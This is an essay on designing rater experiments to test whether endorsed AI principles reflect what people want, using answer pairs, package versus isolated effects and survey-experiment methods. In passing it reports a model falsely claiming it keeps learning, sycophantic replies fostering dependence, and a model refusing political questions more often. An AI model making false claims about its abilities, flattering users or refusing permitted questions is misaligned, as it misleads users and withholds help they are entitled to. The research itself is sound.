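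If raters clearly prefer the non-compliant answer, they disliked something about the compliant one. It may be the behavior itself, the form it took, or the lack of a tip that the designer cut to equalize the lengths. For example, people might reject "The evidence is uncertain and could change" as clumsy but welcome a simple "probably". A second set of pairs with different wording, or with the tip in both answers, can test these explanations. If people who endorsed the statement still prefer the non-compliant answer, they probably don't want that behavior in answers to prompts like these.

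## Principles that cannot be isolated in a pair of answers

Some public statements cannot be tested by any minimal-contrast pair, however carefully written. The table lists seven reasons, each with a statement from Huang and colleagues' consultation and the best substitute test.

| Why a pair fails | Statement | Substitute test |
|---|---|---|
| The principle covers overall quality | "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible." | Ordinary comparisons of whole answers, and a separate pair for each kind of help |
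| Following it changes something else that people care about | The AI should refuse to advise on unlawful acts | One comparison that includes the side effect and one that holds it fixed |
| It describes a pattern across many answers | "Everyone should be treated equally well." | Sets of answers to matched prompts |
| It concerns whole conversations or later consequences | "The AI should help communities flourish together" | Complete conversations, or trials that last for weeks |
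| It requires abilities outside the text | "The AI should report illegal activity" | Records of an AI's actions, or written scenarios |
| It ranks one value above another | The AI should protect free speech even when the content may be harmful | Four answers that cross the two values |
| People disagree about what counts as following it | "The AI should be fair" | A comparison of each rater's choice with that rater's own reading |

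### Overall quality

If the principle is to be as helpful as possible, the target attribute includes nearly everything raters care about, such as accuracy, detail and clarity. These were off-target differences in a test of respect, but here they are part of the target, so the designer has almost nothing left to hold fixed. The public constitution also has principles that favor the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most worthwhile", and these have the same problem.

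Checking compliance separately doesn't help much either. "Which answer is more helpful?" is nearly the same question as "Which answer would you rather get?", so a study is almost guaranteed to find that people prefer the more helpful answer.

Ordinary pairs of answers are a good test of overall helpfulness. The comparisons that Huang and colleagues collected measured it, though they provided little information about respect. A designer who wants more detail can test one kind of help at a time, such as a worked example or a warning about a common mistake. These tests show which kinds of help people value, but even together they don't test helpfulness in general. Since hardly anyone opposes helpfulness, it may be more useful to find out what people would give up for it.

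### When following the principle changes something else

Suppose a student asks where to download an expensive textbook without paying. One answer names a pirate site. Another refuses and says nothing more. A third declines to name a pirate site but mentions that the university library lends the ebook for free. Raters value getting the book at 2 points and an AI that doesn't assist with piracy at 1 point.

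| Comparison | What the gap contains | Gap | Share choosing the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal against pirate site | Lawfulness gained, book lost | 1 − 2 = −1 | 27% |
| Refusal with library tip against pirate site | Lawfulness gained | 1 | 73% |

The raters' values are the same in both comparisons, but the majorities are opposite because the comparisons test different things. The comparison with the bare refusal tests whether people would give up the book to keep the AI within the law, while the one with the refusal and library tip tests whether they care about lawfulness when they can get the book either way.

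The first comparison measures a *package effect*, the effect of a behavior together with everything that usually comes with it. The second measures an *isolated effect*, where the rest stays fixed. To define them more exactly, let Y(a, c) be a reader's rating of an answer, where a is 1 if the answer follows the principle and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the rest of the text:

package effect = average of Y(1, c) over the c usual in compliant answers − average of Y(0, c) over the c usual in non-compliant answers

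isolated effect = average of [ Y(1, c) − Y(0, c) ] over the same c for both

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, call the package effect the "natural" effect. The isolated effect depends on the distribution c that the researcher chooses for the rest of the text. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* suggests two practical choices, which are to use the rest of the text as it occurs in all texts or only in texts that have the attribute. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* uses the second. To learn whether politeness affects how fast people answer emails, one would start with polite emails and ask what would happen if only the politeness changed. The choice matters when the value of a behavior depends on its surroundings. An apology, for example, may be worth more in a refusal than in an answer that gives the user everything they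 wanted.

Balance is hard to isolate because presenting another side adds content. Suppose a user asks whether cities should ban cars from their centers, and an answer gives two arguments in favor. Adding two arguments against makes the answer balanced but also doubles the number of arguments. The designer could hold the amount of content fixed by comparing two arguments on each side with four arguments in favor. But the one-sided answer then covers its side in more depth, so raters have to weigh balance against depth. The designer should report which comparison they used, since people who want balance when it adds information may not want it when it replaces information.

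A pair of answers can isolate a behavior only if the rest of the answer can be the same with and without it. This condition, called overlap, holds in the textbook example only because a free, lawful copy exists. It fails when a user asks how to forge a signature, because no answer can both refuse to give instructions and give them, so the effect of giving them cannot be isolated.

Overlap can also be poor when a combination of traits is rare but possible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that complete answers are rarely succinct and that questions about work rarely get informal answers. A designer can often write the missing kind of answer, such as a casual reply to a question about invoices.

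Statistical methods like the one in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* can help when overlap seems to fail only because the full text reveals the attribute. With the forged signature, overlap actually fails, and neither better editing nor better statistics will fix that. The same is true of the statement that the AI should provide "all possible solutions to questions", because an answer with ten solutions can't have the same content as an answer with one.

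### What raters read into an answer

Even when two answers differ in only one sentence, raters may believe the answers differ in other ways. A rater who reads a refusal to name a pirate site may infer that the site spreads viruses, and prefer the refusal for that reason.

Political scientists face this problem in surveys with invented scenarios. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a scenario *information equivalent* if respondents have the same beliefs about its background in both. They repeated an experiment on whether people are less willing to attack democracies, in which 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and was either a democracy or not. Respondents who read that it was a democracy were more likely to think it was richer, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United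 States. The two groups differed on all ten background beliefs that the researchers measured.

They tried three remedies. Telling respondents that the scenario was general and not about a specific country hardly helped. Stating facts about the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those points but left large ones on wealth, religion and race. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided the form of government. In one version a president survives a shooting and the country stays democratic, and in the other the president dies and the army takes over. In this case, people were less willing to attack a democracy under all the designs.

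Dafoe and colleagues recommend *placebo tests*, which ask about background facts that should be the same in both versions. For the vitamin D pair, the designer could show each person one answer and ask whether hand washing lowers the risk of a cold. If people who saw the flag trust that tip more, the flag has changed what they believe about the rest of the answer.

That isn't necessarily a fault, because real users would probably make the same inference, and it may be one reason they want flags. It is a fault if the inference is false or wouldn't occur in normal use, as with the imagined viruses. The designer can then tell all raters that the site is safe, but adding details makes a scenario less believable, which Dafoe and colleagues call the plausibility constraint.

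Randomization can help isolate some principles. If raters know that the tone of each answer was chosen at random, they can't infer anything about the AI's competence from a warm tone. This wouldn't work for flags, because a flag is meant to reflect the evidence, and one that appears at random doesn't.

### Patterns across answers

A single answer can't show whether an AI treats everyone equally well. If a man and a woman with the same job each ask how large a raise to request, and the AI suggests 10% to him and 6% to her, each answer looks reasonable on its own.

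The designer can instead show raters two sets of answers. In the first, the AI suggests 8% to both people. In the second, it suggests 10% to one person and 6% to the other, and the woman gets the higher figure in half of these unequal sets. The average is 8% in every set, so greater generosity can't explain a preference for equal treatment.

The raters also need to know that both people have the same experience and current pay, or they may imagine differences that justify the advice. In another of Dafoe and colleagues' experiments, respondents read about a welfare applicant with a name like Emily or Latoya. Even when the description included an assessment of the applicant's work, the name affected what respondents assumed about her childhood and about whether she would have another child.

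To test whether a model actually treats people equally, Huang and colleagues used BBQ, a benchmark that measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased than the one trained on Anthropic's principles in all nine categories, including age, disability and religion. This is evidence about the models' behavior across many answers, but it doesn't show how much people value the difference.

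Political neutrality, too, is often a pattern across responses. OpenAI's Model Spec says that the model should generally fulfill requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". A rater who sees the model write a speech for a conservative can't judge much about its neutrality without also seeing what it writes for a liberal.

### Conversations and later consequences

According to one public statement, the AI should always ask questions to better understand what the user needs. The value of asking depends on what happens next, so it is better to show raters complete conversations than a pair of answers in which one asks a question and the other guesses. In one conversation, the AI asks, the user explains, and the AI then gives the right answer. In others, the AI guesses immediately, sometimes correctly and sometimes not.

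The result then depends on how often the guess is wrong. Suppose raters prefer asking 80% of the time when the alternative is a wrong guess, but only 30% when it is a right one. Asking wins 65% of comparisons if 70% of guesses are wrong, and 45% if 30% are wrong. The designer should therefore estimate how often a real model guesses wrong before deciding how many conversations of each kind to show.

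Other statements concern effects that raters can't see in any conversation. The public constitution favors the response most likely to "promote good mental health", but raters can only judge whether an answer sounds as if it would, and they may be wrong. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic replies higher in quality, although such replies made them less inclined to act prosocially and promoted dependence. A better test would be to randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot for several weeks and then measure their mental health.

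Such a trial can still miss harms that arise only at scale. Sending a million persuasive political messages tailored to individual voters may be harmful even if any one of them would be harmless. When OpenAI reviewed proposed changes to its Model Spec, it considered whether permissive rules could enable mass manipulation, a risk that its participants' rankings could not reveal. The company concluded that larger changes need more deliberation and expert input. A designer could describe such risks to participants and let them discuss the rule, but that would measure their informed opinion of a policy rather than their reaction to an answer.

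### Abilities outside the text

The moderators for Huang and colleagues removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the model's principles would not enable it to report anything. They removed a statement about staying up to date with current events for the same reason. In a response pair testing the reporting principle, the compliant answer could only say "I have reported this to the police". Raters would be judging a false claim, and many would take it as a threat.

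A principle that stayed in the constitution had a similar problem. It favors the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the model trained on it whether it could learn new things, it began its reply with "Absolutely!" and said that it gets smarter as it sees more data. The model trained on Anthropic's principles correctly replied that it could not learn after its training. A response can therefore satisfy the principle's wording by claiming an ability the model lacks.

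If a model has the necessary tools, the designer can run it in a simulated office and show raters a record of what it did. In one record, the model might find a forged invoice and email the auditor, and in the other it might tell only the user. If the model lacks the tools, the designer can describe the behavior in a written scenario. In some cases the AI should report someone who is innocent, because raters may otherwise assume that everyone it reports is guilty.

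Scenarios also need to explain why the AI has the ability. Otherwise, raters may assume that a company with a reporting assistant has had trouble with fraud. The designer could say that the company gave the assistant to half of its offices by lottery. Dafoe and colleagues tried something similar in an experiment on whether subsidized childcare makes people more willing to accept a promotion. A lottery for childcare places reduced false inferences about the employer but didn't eliminate them. The researchers suggest that people who lost the lottery may have assumed there were few places, so the designer should also state the odds.

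### One value above another

In one of their own statements, which did not become a principle, the researchers wrote that the AI should "protect free speech and not engage in censorship", even when the content could be harmful or offensive. To test this, a designer might show raters a user's draft speech that gives a councillor's home address and urges people to go there at night. One answer only corrects the spelling, and the other also removes that passage. If most raters prefer the second answer, they may care little about free speech, or they may value it but value the councillor's safety more.

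The two values can't vary independently in answers to this prompt, because removing the harmful passage is itself the censorship. The designer can separate them by adding a second prompt, whose draft is rude about the councillor's policies but endangers nobody. Each prompt has one answer that keeps the user's words and one that cuts the offending passage. The table shows two invented groups of raters.

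| Raters | Keep the words, harmless draft | Keep the words, harmful draft |
|---|---|---|
| Value free speech at 0 and avoiding this harm at 1 | 50% | 27% |
| Value free speech at 1 and avoiding this harm at 2 | 73% | 27% |

The harmless draft can distinguish the groups, which the harmful draft alone can't do. For each group, the weight of the harm is the difference between the gap in one draft and the gap in the other. This assumes that free speech has the same weight in both drafts, so the passages should be about equally long and equally central to the speech.

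The statement also includes "even when", which means that free speech should win at any level of harm. One loss shows that raters don't want this, but a win shows only that they accept that particular harm. The designer should therefore test several levels and report where the preference reverses. Raters in the second group would keep the words 62% of the time if the harm were worth 0.5 points, and would split evenly at 1 point.

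Consultations often leave such conflicts unresolved. Huang and colleagues decided whether to include each principle separately and left the trade-offs to the model. Two of their seed statements ranked values, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the two opinion groups to enter the constitution. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged behaviors "in isolation, without weighing tradeoffs between principles". It gives the example of people judging erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. The answers that participants ranked did not systematically vary two values in combination.

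Training data can have the same gap. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a dataset in which raters judged answers to everyday requests on helpfulness and answers to provocative requests on harmlessness. They trained reward models on it, then tested whether the models could predict how someone who cares about helpfulness would judge answers to the provocative requests, and how someone who cares about harmlessness would judge answers to the everyday ones. The models' accuracy was just under 55%, barely better than chance. It improved when the training data included more of the missing combinations.

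### When people disagree about what counts

Suppose a manager asks how to divide a $300 bonus between two employees, one of whom worked twice as many hours. One answer recommends $150 each, and the other recommends $200 and $100. People who agree that "The AI should be fair" may disagree about which answer is fair. As with the vitamin D statement, the designer can write a separate specification for each reading, but must then also match each rater with the reading they hold.

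To test whether people prefer the answer they consider fair, the designer can ask them which of the two answers is fair and, some weeks later, which answer they would rather get to a similar question. Suppose 60% consider the proportional split fair, 40% consider the equal split fair, and 70% of each group later choose the kind of answer they called fair. The proportional split then gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the votes. This looks close to a tie, although most people chose what they consider fair. Some of them may have called an answer fair because they preferred it, and the delay reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

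People who agree on what a principle means can still follow it in different ways. An answer can become more respectful by dropping an insult, thanking the user or taking a naive question seriously. Epidemiologists have argued about a similar problem. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* describes Hernán and Taubman's argument that the effect of obesity on mortality is ill-defined because ways of losing weight, such as exercise and liposuction, may affect mortality differently. On this view, researchers should name the intervention before they ask about its effect.

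Critics consider this too strict. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that researchers could no longer call high blood pressure or high cholesterol a cause of anything. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* defends the view that causes exist whether or not anyone can manipulate them, and that manipulation is only a convenient way to study them.

Each pair should specify how the answer becomes more respectful, but a general claim about respect needs pairs that show respect in several ways. If dropping an insult wins 80% of votes and thanking the user wins 45%, the average is a poor estimate of either. Wibisono and Wang define the effect of a feature by shifting the whole mix of texts toward those that show it strongly, so they don't have to choose one version. But the result depends on the mix, so a chatbot that shows respect mainly by thanking people would get a different result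 from one that mainly avoids insults.

### Testing the package or isolating the behavior

The main argument for testing a principle together with the traits that usually accompany it is that users will get them together. Lin and colleagues chose to study natural effects because some attributes almost always occur together. For example, optimism usually comes with positive emotion, and the effect of optimism without it is hard to interpret. Many participants in a consultation may also have had a combination of traits in mind. Someone who votes for a friendly AI probably imagines warm, chatty answers rather than a standard answer with one friendly sentence.

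Training can also add behavior that no designer would think to include. The model trained on the public's principles declined to give political opinions more often than the one trained on Anthropic's, and Huang and colleagues think the principles about impartiality probably explain this. A hand-written pair about impartiality would have compared a balanced answer with a one-sided one and missed the refusals.

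To measure the package for one principle, a developer could train two models that differ only in whether their constitution includes it, then have raters compare the models' unedited answers to the same prompts. Huang and colleagues trained models this way to compare whole constitutions, keeping the data, settings and random seeds the same. Putting the principles in the models' instructions would require no extra training, but might produce different side effects.

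The argument for isolating the behavior anyway is that the side effects that come with it depend on the model and setting. If the next model refuses more tactfully, people may like its refusals better even though their values haven't changed. Lin and colleagues found that the effects of linguistic attributes on whether people considered a comment hateful differed significantly between two social media sites. Isolated effects can also vary between settings, but they don't change just because a model's side effects do.

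Isolating the behavior also shows what to fix. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* gives the example of AI-written texts that contain both factual errors and inflammatory language. If readers react badly, the combined effect of the two doesn't show whether the developer should correct the facts, the tone or both.

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the package effect, while the isolated effect is better evidence of whether people who endorsed a statement want the behavior itself. Measuring both, where possible, is worth the extra work. In the textbook example, the bare refusal lost and the refusal with the library tip won, so the developer should keep the principle and make the refusals more helpful. In the forged signature example, only the package effect can be measured. The designer should then report the result as a preference between refusing and helping,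 and if the refusal loses, should not conclude that people don't care whether the AI helps with crimes.
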